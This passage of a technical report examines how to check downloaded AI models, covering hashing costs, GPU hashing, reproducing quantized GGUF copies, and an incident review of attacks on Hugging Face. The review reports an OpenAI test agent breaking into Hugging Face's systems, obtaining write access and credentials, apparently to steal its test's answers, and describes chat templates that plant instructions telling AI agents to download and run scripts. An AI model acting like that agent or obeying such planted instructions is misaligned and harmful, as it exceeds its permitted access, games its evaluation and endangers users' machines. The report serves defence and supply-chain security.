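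| Model | Size (GB) | Time to hash (seconds) | GB per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30 | 1.05 | 29 |
| gemma-7b | 48 | 1.73 | 28 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 262 | 157 | 1.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 263 | 167 | 1.6 |
| falcon-180B | 334 | 266 | 1.3 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2,276 | 1,941 | 1.2 |

Signing added about half a second to the hashing time, mostly for the call to Sigstore's log. Verifying the signature added only about 6 milliseconds, because the tool does it offline. Almost all the time goes into hashing, so verifying a signature takes about as long as checking the files against a pinned digest.

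Mixtral-8x22B is five and a half times the size of gemma-7b but took 91 times as long to hash. Linux keeps recently used files in spare memory, so the server could read the smaller models from there. The four largest models did not fit into 240 gigabytes of memory, so the server had to read them from disk, which was much slower.

The times for the smaller models are therefore too short for a file that has to be read from disk. At the speeds measured for the four largest models, gemma-2b would take roughly 8 to 12 seconds instead of 0.88. Chunking would also help much less, because a single core hashing 1.2 gigabytes a second is almost as fast as that disk.

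### How much hashing adds to a download

At one gigabit per second, the 263-gigabyte Llama-3.1-70B repository takes about 2,100 seconds (35 minutes) to download. Hashing it afterwards takes another 167 seconds, which adds 8%. This percentage doesn't depend on the size of the model. If a file of S gigabytes downloads at d gigabytes per second and the computer hashes h gigabytes per second, hashing adds a fraction (S/h) ÷ (S/d) = d/h to the download time.

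| Connection | Time to download 263 GB | Added by hashing afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 5 hours 50 minutes | 0.8% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 35 minutes | 8% |
| 10 gigabits per second | 3.5 minutes | 80% |

Downloading a 300-terabyte image dataset at one gigabit per second would take about 28 days, while one processor core could hash it in about three, not counting the extra time needed to open billions of small files.

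A program can avoid most of the extra wait by hashing the data as it arrives, as PyTorch's download code does when a caller requests a check. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, compared this with hashing after the download on a rented server with 32 gigabytes of memory. The test files were the size of models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters.

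| | 14 GB file | 140 GB file |
|---|---|---|
| Download without hashing | 190.3 seconds | 2,220.4 seconds |
| Hash during the download | 190.4 seconds | 2,219.8 seconds |
| Hash after the download | 203.6 seconds | 3,406.8 seconds |

Hashing during the download made no measurable difference to the total time, because one core could hash much faster than the data arrived. Hashing afterwards added 7% for the smaller file, which fitted in memory, but 53% for the larger one, which the server had to read from disk again. The disk read only 125 megabytes a second, so rereading 140 gigabytes would take about 18 minutes, close to the measured delay of 20 minutes. The files came from a storage server on the same machine, so the percentages would differ on a real network, but hashing a file too large for memory afterwards would still require a second read.

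Hashing during the download checks only the bytes that came over the network, not the bytes stored on disk. Meta's developers added their command because large files can easily be corrupted while being written to disk, and only a second read would catch that. Some programs also download several parts of a file at once. They can't feed those parts into an ordinary SHA-256 computation as they arrive, because it needs the bytes in order, but they could hash separate chunks in any order.

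Publishers already do much of this work. Hugging Face's Python client computes a SHA-256 digest of each file before uploading it, and until March 2026 its Xet component then computed the same digest again. A change to the Xet code (XciD, 2026, *feat*) let the client pass on the digest it already had. During the period of duplicate hashing, the client did not hash ordinary downloads.

### Laptops and clusters

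Hashing is slower on a small machine, and chunking may not help. When Sigstore repeated its test on a cloud machine with two virtual processors and four gigabytes of memory, verifying the 14-gigabyte model took about two minutes with or without chunks. This is close to a worst case, since a recent laptop has more memory and a faster disk. Even so, verification would add about 11% to the 19 minutes it would take to download the model at 100 megabits per second.

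Checking a file at every load, rather than once, makes the user wait each time. At 1.2 gigabytes a second, OpenAI's loader for Whisper takes about two and a half seconds to hash the largest model at each load. That delay is easy to overlook in a program that runs for an hour but annoying in one that transcribes a single sentence.

Companies that serve models to many users load them far more often. They commonly use Kubernetes, a system that runs programs across a cluster of machines, and start extra copies of a model when demand rises. KServe, a model-serving platform for Kubernetes, usually downloads the weights again for every copy. In Kliukovkin's tests, starting another copy this way took 40.7 minutes with a 140-gigabyte file, and hashing the file during the download would have added almost no time. Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe hash models as it downloads them and refuse to start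 any whose digest is wrong.

When the machine already had the file in a local cache, starting another copy took 11.7 seconds. A separate pass to hash the cached file would have taken about 18 minutes on that disk and cancelled the benefit of the cache. But the comparison is a little unfair to hashing, because the test used a tiny working model padded with random data, so the program never had to read the full 140 gigabytes. A real model server would have to read all the weights anyway and could hash them as it read. Hashing would then delay the start only if the storage could deliver data faster than the processor could hash it.

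### Hashing on the graphics processor

Some AI servers have storage that fast and can load weights straight into the memory of the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model, bypassing the main processor (CPU). An ordinary digest check would send the data through the CPU. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, moved the hashing to the GPU. They wanted to make it practical to check a model every time it loads, because an insider could alter the stored copy after an earlier check.

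The Sentry system divides a model's weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes thousands of them at once, and combines the digests in a Merkle tree. A model's layers are usually scattered across GPU memory, and copying them into one continuous region before hashing would double the memory needed. Sentry's fastest version avoids this by reading each layer where it is. For GPT2-XL, an 8.6-gigabyte model, this version needed only 54 megabytes of extra memory.

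Gan and Ghodsi report speedups of up to 269 times for models, compared with Python's standard hashing library, which processes a model in sequence on one of the test machine's 64 CPU cores. That speedup is for SHA3, a newer hash function than SHA-256. The baseline is much faster with SHA-256, because modern CPUs have special instructions for it. The largest speedup with SHA-256 was 30 times on the same GPU and 52 times on an A100, a GPU built for data centers.

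A CPU that hashed chunks in parallel would close much of the remaining gap. The 128-processor server that Meiklejohn and colleagues used hashed gemma-7b from memory at 28 gigabytes a second, about 23 times the speed of sequential hashing in Sigstore's test. The machines differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of Sentry's advantage with SHA-256 comes from hashing in parallel, which a large CPU can also do. The GPU's own advantages are that the weights are already in its memory and the CPU's cores stay free for other work.

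Because training programs may shuffle a dataset's examples, Sentry hashes each example separately and adds up the digests with a form of addition that gives the same total in any order. The speedup of up to 180 times applies only to this authentication step. Overall, loading and preparing the data became up to 27 times faster for CIFAR-10, a set of small images, and 10 times faster for HellaSwag, a set of text questions. Part of that gain came from moving other work to the GPU, such as resizing and rotating the images.

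These datasets are tiny by current standards. The 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10 take up about 154 megabytes uncompressed, and one core could hash them as a single file in a fraction of a second. The total is also incomplete until the last example has been processed, so the model has already trained on a poisoned dataset once by the time Sentry detects it. A user who wants to reject bad data before training still needs a separate check.

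Sentry's model digest covers the weights as they appear in GPU memory, not the files in the repository. A publisher would have to sign a digest computed the same way. The user would have to check the settings and chat template separately, but those files are small, so checking them would take almost no time.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) proposed a similar system that would work on GPUs from different manufacturers. The two Intel researchers also want to use security hardware to prove that nobody tampered with the check itself. They write that their approach reduces the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds, but they report no timings, and their "Performance Results" section is empty.

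Their other figures show how much the claim depends on where the data is. They expect hashing to take less than a millisecond per gigabyte, or more than 1,000 gigabytes a second. But they put the link between main memory and the GPU at 32 gigabytes a second, so copying a 100-gigabyte model to the GPU would take at least three seconds. Reading it from a disk like the one in Meiklejohn and colleagues' tests would take about a minute. The proposal is also meant to stop an attacker from changing a model between the check and its use, but the sample code for PyTorch hashes the file and then reads it from disk again to load it, so an attacker could replace the file between the two reads.

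### Who has to wait

For someone who downloads a model once and keeps it, computing time is a weak reason not to check it. The program can hash the file as it arrives, and even a separate pass usually takes much less time than the download. The wait becomes noticeable if the program hashes the file only after the download and the user has a very fast connection or a slow disk. Hashing Llama 3.1 405B takes several minutes, according to Meta, but downloading the full 2,276-gigabyte repository at one gigabit per second takes about five hours.

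Hashing time is an obstacle for operators who repeatedly load large models from fast storage and want to check them every time. Suppose a server can read 10 gigabytes a second and starts a new copy of a 140-gigabyte model whenever demand rises. Loading the weights takes 14 seconds, but hashing them in sequence on one core takes about two minutes, during which expensive GPUs sit idle. Hashing chunks in parallel on a dozen free cores would roughly keep pace with the storage. If the CPU has no cores to spare, or the weights bypass it, the operator needs something like Sentry, or has to check each model once and then prevent changes to the stored copy.

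## Converted and quantized copies of signed models

Suppose Finch, the invented lab from the signing example, has signed a version of finch-chat with eight billion 16-bit weights. The weights take up 16 gigabytes, too much for many laptops, so people who run the model at home often download a quantized copy of about 5 gigabytes from somebody else's repository. Because the copy's bytes are different, it matches no digest in Finch's signed manifest. Users can confirm that Finch released the original, but not that their copy was made from it.

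### How quantization changes a file

Quantization rewrites a model's weights with fewer bits. Small copies for home use usually come in the GGUF file format, and many publishers make them with llama.cpp, an open-source program that can also run them. In a common 4-bit type, llama.cpp divides the weights into blocks of 32 and stores a scale and an offset for each block. It replaces each weight with a code from 0 to 15, and later recovers an approximate value:

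weight ≈ scale × code − offset

With a scale of 0.02 and an offset of 0.15, a weight of 0.034 is stored as the code 9, which decodes to 0.03. llama.cpp searches for the scale that gives the smallest total error over the block. A tiny difference in the arithmetic can make this search choose a different scale, which shifts every weight in the block and may change some of the codes.

The bytes of the finished file depend on:

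- the full-precision weights, along with the tokenizer, chat template and other settings that go into the same file;
- the recipe, which sets the quantization type for each tensor (a tensor is one array of weights, and a model has hundreds);
- the calibration data, usually an importance matrix, which someone computes by running the model on sample text so that the search can favor the weights that matter most;
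- the software environment, meaning the release of llama.cpp, the compiler that built it, the compiler's settings and the type of processor.

### What the publishers of popular copies record

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) asked how many popular GGUF files an outsider could rebuild bit for bit. In August 2026 they took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face and dropped two that contained no GGUF weights. For each of the other 198, they chose one file, read its header and looked for the full-precision weights, the version of the quantization program, the software environment and, if the publisher had used one, the importance matrix.

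None of the 198 had all four. In 148 cases, the weights and any importance matrix were available, and only the record of the program version and environment was missing. This count is generous because it accepts the weights of a model's declared base model, which for a fine-tuned model are the weights from before fine-tuning. If the repository itself must include a full-precision GGUF file, the number falls to 111.

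The zero was partly unavoidable, because GGUF has no standard field for the compiler, processor or build settings. Liu and Tsai therefore also searched the model cards, which are description pages written by publishers. Nineteen cards gave the llama.cpp release and one gave partial build settings, but none named the compiler or the type of processor used for quantization.

### Rebuilding eight files

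Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild some of the files. They chose four repositories from a publisher called bartowski, who discloses more than most. The model cards name the llama.cpp release, and the repositories include the full-precision weights and the importance matrix. From each repository they took a 4-bit file (Q4_K_M) and an 8-bit file (Q8_0). They compared only the weights, tensor by tensor, because llama.cpp records the importance matrix's location on the publisher's computer in the metadata, so digests of the whole files would differ even if the weights matched.

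Using only the information on the cards, they reproduced one file of the eight. They then supplied two settings that the cards leave out.

| Files | Card alone | Both settings, x86 | Both settings, arm64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, 2B and 4B, 4-bit | No | Exact | Exact |
| Qwen3.5 4B, 8-bit | No | Exact | Exact |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B and 2B, 8-bit | No | Exact | One tensor differs |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 8-bit | Exact | Exact | Exact |
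| Qwen2.5 7B, 4-bit | No | No | No |

That makes seven of eight on x86, the processor type in most PCs, and five of eight on arm64, the type in recent Macs.

One missing setting was the recipe, meaning the quantization type used for each tensor. "Q4_K_M" names a preset, but bartowski had changed the types of 75 to 100 tensors for the Qwen3.5 models. Anyone can read the types actually used from the finished file's header. For the smallest model, Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce all 23 published quantization types. They reproduced none from the type's name alone, but all 23 once they copied the recipe.

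The other setting controls floating-point contraction, in which the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one step that rounds once instead of twice. For example, suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits calculates 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60. In two steps, it rounds 5.6088 to 5.61 and gets 0.01. In one step, it gets 0.0088. Compilers for arm64 contract by default, while an ordinary x86 build of that llama.cpp release does not, so the scale search can give different results on the two machines. Turning contraction off on arm64 made the three smaller 4-bit files match.

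The remaining failures had other causes. On arm64, two 8-bit files failed because each had a tensor with blocks of only zeros, which the two processors store as different codes with the same value. The Qwen2.5 4-bit file came from an older llama.cpp release that is compiled for the exact processor of the computer that builds it. None of six build configurations reproduced the file, and the closest one matched 170 of 339 tensors.

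**The result of 0 out of 198 therefore measures whether publishers recorded the environment they used.** A file without that record counts as a failure, even if someone could guess the environment. An ordinary x86 build reproduced the three Qwen3.5 4-bit files exactly from public information alone, so at least 3 of the 198 files can be reproduced by trying likely settings. Nobody has measured the rate for the rest, and guessing failed for the older Qwen2.5 file.

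Publishers also have to keep the importance matrix itself. Liu and Tsai recomputed a published matrix from the same sample text and the stated release, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published values. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

### A signature from whoever made the copy

The person who quantizes finch-chat could sign the result in the OMS format. Users could then confirm who made the copy and that nobody had altered it since. But a dishonest quantizer can change some weights before signing, and Finch never signed anything that mentions the copy. To show that the copy is faithful, somebody has to quantize Finch's weights again and compare the results.

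An approximate match doesn't prove that a quantized copy is authentic. In one 4-bit model, 0.22% of the weights differed between default arm64 builds and those without floating-point contraction, nearly all by tiny amounts. Liu and Tsai tested whether statistics could separate such harmless differences from tampering. If the verifier doesn't know which environment the quantizer used, someone could make about two million small, evenly scattered changes to a model with 1.5 billion parameters before statistical tests detected them.

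A targeted change needs far fewer edits. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by altering only the stored values for one word. Each edit was small enough to go undetected by all three of their statistical tests, though the same method failed on another prompt. If untampered rebuilds always produce identical bytes, comparing digests reveals even a single altered weight without statistical tests.

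Repeating the quantization and getting an identical file would not reveal that the full-precision weights had been prepared to misbehave only after quantization. Anyone who quantized those weights honestly would produce the same harmful file.

### How Debian rebuilds its packages

Debian has the same problem with ordinary programs. Developers publish source code that people can read, but users install compiled files, and someone who controls the computer that compiles them can add a backdoor that is not in the source. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source, instructions and build environment can create an identical file. People can then expose a backdoor by rebuilding the file independently and finding that their copy differs from the published one.

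When Debian compiles a package, it saves a .buildinfo file describing the build environment. A service called reproduce.debian.net uses this file to repeat the build and compares the result with what Debian distributes. Levsen (2026) reported in a May talk, *reproduce.debian.net*, that the service had reproduced 97.2% of the packages for ordinary x86 PCs in forky, the next Debian release. Users can install a small program that lists which packages on their machine nobody has reproduced.

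Debian now enforces this. In May 2026, Gevers (2026) announced in *bits from the release team* that "Debian must ship reproducible packages". Debian no longer admits new packages that fail the reproducibility test, or packages that used to pass and now fail, to the testing branch, from which it makes its releases. In a follow-up message, Gevers (2026) said maintainers could ask for exceptions. Older packages that have never been reproducible can stay for now.

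Getting this far took more than a decade and, by Levsen's count, over 4,300 fixed bugs. The most common causes of differences were timestamps and folder names that the compiler copies into its output, which developers can remove without changing how the program runs. In quantized models, the differences are in the weights themselves, so publishers have to either record the environment or make sure the weights come out the same in any environment.

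Debian can also refuse a package, whereas anyone can upload a GGUF file to Hugging Face without a build record. PyPI is similarly open, and its results are closer to those for models. In a study summarized by Reproducible Builds (2026), two automated tools rebuilt popular Python packages, and 15.4% and 19.1% of the rebuilds were identical to the published files.

### Four remedies

Finch could publish and sign its own quantized copies, so users would not have to trust anyone new. IBM already publishes quantized copies of selected Granite models, and its *gguf* describes an automated process that converts, quantizes and tests them before publishing them under the company's name. But other people still make their own copies, even of models IBM quantizes. One of the files Liu and Tsai rebuilt was bartowski's 4-bit version of such a model, Granite 4.2 3B.

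Third parties could instead sign a record of everything that went into the copy. Liu and Tsai recommend that it include digests of the full-precision weights and the importance matrix, the recipe, the environment, and the tokenizer and other settings. The record remains unverified until someone repeats the process, so Liu and Tsai suggest that independent rebuilders do this and post their results in a transparency log, where ordinary users can look up whether a copy was reproduced.

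Existing proposals leave out some of what someone needs to rebuild a quantized copy. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026), an internet standards draft, proposes signed evidence for each stage from training data to a model's answers, including quantization. According to Liu and Tsai, the draft includes a digest of the quantization program but doesn't require the importance matrix or enough detail to build an equivalent program on another machine.

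Deterministic builds would make these records shorter and rebuilding more reliable. A proposed change to llama.cpp, still awaiting approval in September 2026, turns off contraction in the quantization code. In Liu and Tsai's test of four quantization types, only one gave identical files on x86 and arm64 with default settings, but all four did with contraction off. They also tested a 4-bit model with 1.5 billion parameters, whose perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, rose from 10.744 to 10.750 with contraction off. This 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from chance. They measured perplexity for only one model on one set of text, but there is little reason to expect such small rounding differences to cause a large loss.

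Checking only a sample of the copy saves less than it seems to. If a quantizer has altered m of a file's N groups of weights, rebuilding k random groups catches the change with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−km/N). A model with seven billion parameters has about 27 million groups of 256 weights. If 100 of them are altered, the verifier has to rebuild about 810,000 groups for a 95% chance of detection. The verifier also has to download all 14 gigabytes of original weights, because an ordinary digest can only be checked against the whole file.

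**Hardware attestation** makes a second build unnecessary. Some processors can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of which program ran. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which such a machine receives the original model, quantizes it, hashes both versions and publishes a signed statement linking the two digests. This works even if the original is kept secret, when outsiders couldn't rebuild the quantized copy themselves. In the prototype, running a model on a CPU cost 2.2 times as much inside the protected area as outside. A similar extra cost would matter less for quantization, which is done only once per file.

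Users then have to trust the hardware maker and the program. The signed statement identifies the program by a digest, and the program's build has to be reproducible for users to check which source code that digest belongs to. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 applications that run in protected hardware. Only 27 came with both source code and a reference to compare against. The researchers reproduced ten of these, but needed unpublished information from the developers for three of the ten.

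*Kettle* (2026) describes a choice between doing the work of repeating a build and trusting hardware attestation. For GGUF files, repeating the quantization looks better where the original weights are public, because llama.cpp quantizes on an ordinary CPU and one compiler setting removes most of the differences. Attestation makes more sense for secret weights and for quantization methods that run on GPUs, where it may not be possible to repeat the work exactly. It would still require a reproducible quantization program, but reproducing one program is less work than reproducing thousands of models.

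### Format conversions and fine-tuned models

The publisher's signature also doesn't cover a copy of the model in a different file format, even if every weight keeps its value. Before quantizing a model, people usually convert the publisher's files to a 16-bit GGUF file, and a dishonest converter could alter the weights. Liu and Tsai repeated this conversion for one Qwen model and got a file identical to the published one. A newer version of the converter produced the same weights but different metadata, so a record of a conversion needs to include the converter's version.

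Fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new data, is much harder to check. The weights are supposed to change, so comparing them with the original reveals little. A verifier would have to repeat the training on the same data, which is often private. Even then, small rounding differences on GPUs can grow over thousands of steps, so the resulting weights may not match.

That leaves signed records, like those CoSAI proposes, and hardware attestation. Researchers disagree about whether the hardware is ready. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says that fine-tuning large models entirely in protected hardware is impractical because of memory limits and slower processing. *Atlas* (2025) cites experiments with models like Llama 2 in which the protection added less than 10% to the running time. Model size may explain part of the difference.

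## Which recorded attacks a check would have stopped

In most recorded attacks on people who download models, the attackers uploaded harmful files to their own accounts. Digests and signatures do little against this, because users receive exactly the files the account's owner published. There seems to be no confirmed case of someone replacing an honest publisher's weights on a hub. That is only partly reassuring, because intruders have had opportunities to do so and few users compare digests, which would reveal the change.

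### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws when an AI agent in the test broke into Hugging Face's production systems. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) dates the attack to July 9–13. The agent was reportedly inside Hugging Face for about two and a half days of that period (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*).

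Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) reported no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's longer account from later that month. In that account, Hugging Face concluded that the agent was trying to steal the answers to its test, and that the only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets apparently connected with the test.

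This is plausible, since an agent looking for answers had no obvious reason to alter anyone's weights. But the finding rests on Hugging Face's own investigation, and Dubach points out that the agent obtained write permissions. Hugging Face found no unauthorized change in the software it shipped and no database write from the machines it examined, but this does not prove that nothing changed. Another intruder with similar access might have wanted to alter models, and users would then have needed their own way to detect the change.

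The digests stored on Hugging Face would have been weak evidence, because an intruder with full control of the servers could have changed them to match the altered files. A digest from before the intrusion, kept somewhere else, would have been much better. Many users had one without realizing it, because anyone who downloaded a model in June could still hash that copy. They could then have made three checks:

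1. Compare the old copy with Hugging Face's current records, which `hf cache verify` does for the commit the user downloaded. A mismatch would mean that the local file was damaged or that the hub's record had changed.
2. Download the same commit again and hash the files, because a correct record doesn't prove that the hub is sending the right bytes.
3. Look for commits added during the intrusion and ask the publisher about them. An intruder who simply added a new commit would have left the old one intact, so the first two checks would have passed.

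The first check can be done without the weights. A git copy of a repository without its large files takes up little space but includes the pointer files, which contain the large files' digests. A research group could have saved such copies of thousands of models in June and compared their digests with the current ones in July.

Downloading a whole hub again would be impractical, so the group would have to take a sample. Suppose it downloaded 3,000 randomly chosen models and all of them matched their June digests. If one model in 1,000 had been altered, the chance of missing every altered one would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the group could be fairly confident that the true share was below one in 1,000. But on a hub with more than three million models, one in 1,000 is over 3,000 models, and an attacker would probably choose a few popular ones. It would therefore make more sense to start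 with the most downloaded models.

If the models had been signed, users would not have needed a digest saved before the intrusion. IBM signs its Granite models, and control of Hugging Face's servers would not have let an intruder sign as IBM. Anyone who knew IBM's signing identity could still have verified those models after the intrusion.

Users had no reason to run any of these checks until July 16, five days after the agent entered Hugging Face's systems. In the meantime, only programs that checked every download automatically could have protected them.

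### Mir2k and the November 2026 scan

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, and found five malicious GGUF models with 2,428 downloads in total. That is about one in 655,000 repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) puts the number of repositories with GGUF files at 226,310, so about one in 45,000 of those was malicious. The true number of malicious models could be higher, because a scan for hidden data and harmful chat templates cannot detect weights altered to make a model misbehave.

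An account named Mir2k had published two of the five, which made up 1,946 of the downloads. It prepared the attack in two stages:

1. On November 22 and 24, it uploaded the models with a Windows program hidden after the weights, in a part of the file that loaders never read. The program could steal passwords and give the attacker remote control of the computer, but nothing started it. The chat templates were still clean.
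2. On November 26, it replaced both templates. The new ones told the model to begin every reply with a command. If the user pasted the command into PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, it extracted the hidden program from the model file and ran it.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) confirms that copies downloaded before November 26 contain the program but not the trigger. A user who had pinned one of those earlier revisions would have kept the clean template instead of receiving the new one from the main branch. Pinning would not have protected someone who first downloaded the model on November 27, because the pinned revision would have included the trigger. A signature would not have helped, since Mir2k could have signed both versions.

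The other three models came from an account named timdedid and were identical copies of one file. Their template targeted AI agents that can run commands on the user's computer. Whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script. Pinning this file would only have preserved the harmful template.

A digest did help after the discovery, by identifying a malicious file that was still online. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but that a model from timdedid was still available on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. The site's staff read the model's manifest without downloading the weights and found that the SHA-256 digest listed there matched that of a malicious file from the scan. The file would have passed Ollama's own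 check because it matched its manifest. People can also use published digests to search their own disks for known malicious files, which remain there after a hub removes the repository. These searches find only exact copies, so an attacker can evade them by changing one byte.

### Models that imitate well-known ones

Attackers often use the name of a popular model. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, describes seven accounts that published 31 repositories disguised as small test versions of Alibaba's Qwen2. People had downloaded them more than 32,000 times by late October 2026, though one person or automated system can account for many downloads. The most popular, qwen2-tiny, contained no model. If the user allowed its Python code to run, the code installed a program that mined cryptocurrency for the attacker.

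In November 2026, the security company JFrog found a similar fake named llama-3.2-1b-tuned, which stole passwords and keys from the machine that loaded it. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), Hugging Face disabled the account's 13 repositories the same day, and JFrog found no real victims.

Other fakes have posed as the publisher itself. In May 2026, a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter (The Hacker News, 2026). It showed more than 244,000 downloads before its removal, but according to PCrisk's *Hugging Face Pushed Infostealer Via Fake OpenAI Repository*, the attackers had probably inflated the number to push it up the hub's list of popular projects. In a 2023 demonstration called PoisonGPT, the company Mithril Security edited an open model from the research group EleutherAI to give a false answer about the first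 moon landing, then uploaded it under an account name that differed from EleutherAI's by one letter.

A signature could have exposed the fake Privacy Filter and PoisonGPT if the real publishers had signed their models and users had required those signatures. It would have helped much less against qwen2-tiny and llama-3.2-1b-tuned, because their names suggest that someone else adapted the original model, as hobbyists often do. The original publisher's signature doesn't cover adapted copies, so its absence would not have looked suspicious.

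### Exposed access tokens

An attacker can also replace an honest publisher's files by using the publisher's access token, a string that lets a program act on a hub account without a password. In 2023 Lasso Security found 1,681 valid Hugging Face tokens that people had left in public code, including some that could change the models of well-known organizations. In 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorized access to Spaces, its service for hosting apps, and revoked tokens because it suspected that the intruder had reached some of the secrets stored there, according to Dataconomy (2024). OpenAI found that its agent had collected 14 user credentials from a public Hugging Face dataset in July 2026 and confirmed that the accounts had write access.

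None of these reports describes anyone using a token to replace a model's weights, but someone could have done so. A pin would have protected users who stayed on the current version. A signature would also have protected those who installed new versions, unless the publisher's automated workflow signed whatever was in the repository, including a thief's altered file.

### The incidents compared

The last column of the table assumes that the genuine publisher signs every release and that users refuse any copy without that signature. An attacker who publishes under their own name counts as the genuine publisher, so their release would be signed and would pass the check.

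| Incident | Source of the wrong file | TLS | Pinned digest | Publisher's signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged caches in huggingface_hub, fixed June 2026 | Accidental corruption | No | Yes | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion, July 2026 | Compromised host, but no altered models found | No | Yes, if the digest is older than the intrusion | Yes |
| Exposed tokens, 2023–2026 | Stolen publisher account, but no replaced weights reported | No | Yes, for a version already pinned | Yes, unless the thief can also sign |
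| Mir2k, November 2026 | Dishonest publisher | No | Stops the trigger if pinned before November 26 | No |
| timdedid, November 2026 | Dishonest publisher | No | No | No |
| Fake Qwen2 and Llama models, autumn 2026 | Dishonest publisher | No | No | Unlikely, because users expect adapted copies |
| Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter, May 2026 | Dishonest publisher posing as OpenAI | No | Only with a digest from OpenAI | Yes |
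| PoisonGPT, 2023 (demonstration) | Dishonest publisher posing as EleutherAI | No | Only with a digest from EleutherAI | Yes |

In this list, digests are most clearly useful against corruption, because files were actually damaged and comparing digests would have caught it. For the intrusion, the exposed tokens, and two other weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated (reused account names and expired image domains), the table shows what a check would have done if somebody had replaced a file.

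TLS has a "No" in every row because none of these incidents involved a network attacker. That is probably due in part to TLS itself, which nearly all downloads now use.

### Dishonest publishers and the case for signatures

Critics of signing can point out that the harmful downloads in these cases came from dishonest publishers. *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (The Next Web, May 2026) reported hundreds of malicious entries on Hugging Face and ClawHub, a site for sharing AI agent add-ons. If every hub required signatures, these attackers could open free email accounts and sign their uploads. Banning them would achieve little. After Hugging Face removed the first group of accounts in the fake Qwen2 campaign, 19 more repositories appeared within days.

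The recorded attacks are a good reason not to treat a valid signature as a sign of safety. They are a weaker argument against signing, partly because attacks that are easy to find are more likely to be recorded. A researcher can search millions of repositories for suspicious Python code or a hidden Windows program. But altered weights in an honest publisher's repository look like any other weights, and an outsider would need an earlier digest or a signature to notice the change. Few people check either, so such an attack could have happened without anyone reporting it.

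Attackers may also have had little reason to take over a known publisher's account, which requires a stolen token or a break-in. A new account is free and still gets thousands of downloads. The malicious LiteLLM release on PyPI suggests how much further a takeover could spread. In a few hours, it got about 49 times as many downloads as all five models from the November scan, because automated systems installed it. Such systems also download popular models, but they usually don't download a stranger's new repository.

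On present evidence, requiring signatures would have prevented only a small part of the known harm, mainly cases where the attacker posed as a specific publisher. The stronger reason to sign is to limit the damage if someone takes over a major publisher's account or the hub itself. The record has no confirmed cases of this, so nobody can estimate from it how often it will happen, but the exposed tokens and the July intrusion show that it's a realistic possibility.

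### What file scanning and safetensors add

Scanning and safer file formats can help even when the publisher is dishonest, because they deal with the contents of a file instead of its origin. Hugging Face scans uploads with tools from several security companies. These tools mostly look for known malware and dangerous formats, and attackers have found several ways past them:

- The scanners missed the harmful Python code in the fake Qwen2 repositories.
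- JFrog's attacker published a second model with no weights, which gave a weights scanner nothing to inspect and drew no warning.
- Mir2k compressed the hidden program in one of its models, which removed the patterns that antivirus software looks for.
- In a case described by heise online's *Hugging Face*, attackers deliberately damaged their files so that security software could not read them properly, although the harmful code still ran.

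Simply checking the file size would have exposed some of these fakes. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes a 10.2-kilobyte file that was supposed to hold a 24-layer language model but was about 30,000 times too small.

Older PyTorch files use pickle, a Python format that can contain instructions for the computer to carry out when it opens the file. Safetensors, a format developed by Hugging Face, prevents this because its files contain only a header, which lists the name, shape and position of each array of weights, followed by the weights themselves. PyTorch 2.6 and later offer similar protection for pickle files by loading only weights by default, which would have blocked the pickle files in JFrog's first model.

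Safetensors would also have ruled out Mir2k's method of adding a program to the end of the file, because the loader rejects any file that the listed arrays don't fill exactly. But Düzgün notes that models in this format keep their chat templates in separate files, which an attacker can poison just as easily. The fake Qwen2 attack used separate Python files, so a safe format for the weights would not have stopped it. The format also doesn't protect the values of the weights, so an intruder can change any of them and still have a valid safetensors file.

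These measures work best with a pinned digest. Suppose a company had scanned one of the Mir2k models on November 25 with a tool that examined only chat templates. The model would have passed because its template was still clean. If the company's programs loaded the model from the main branch, they would have received the harmful template the next day without another scan. If they instead accepted only a file that matched the scanned file's digest, they would have rejected the update until someone had scanned it too.

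## Why few publishers sign and few users check

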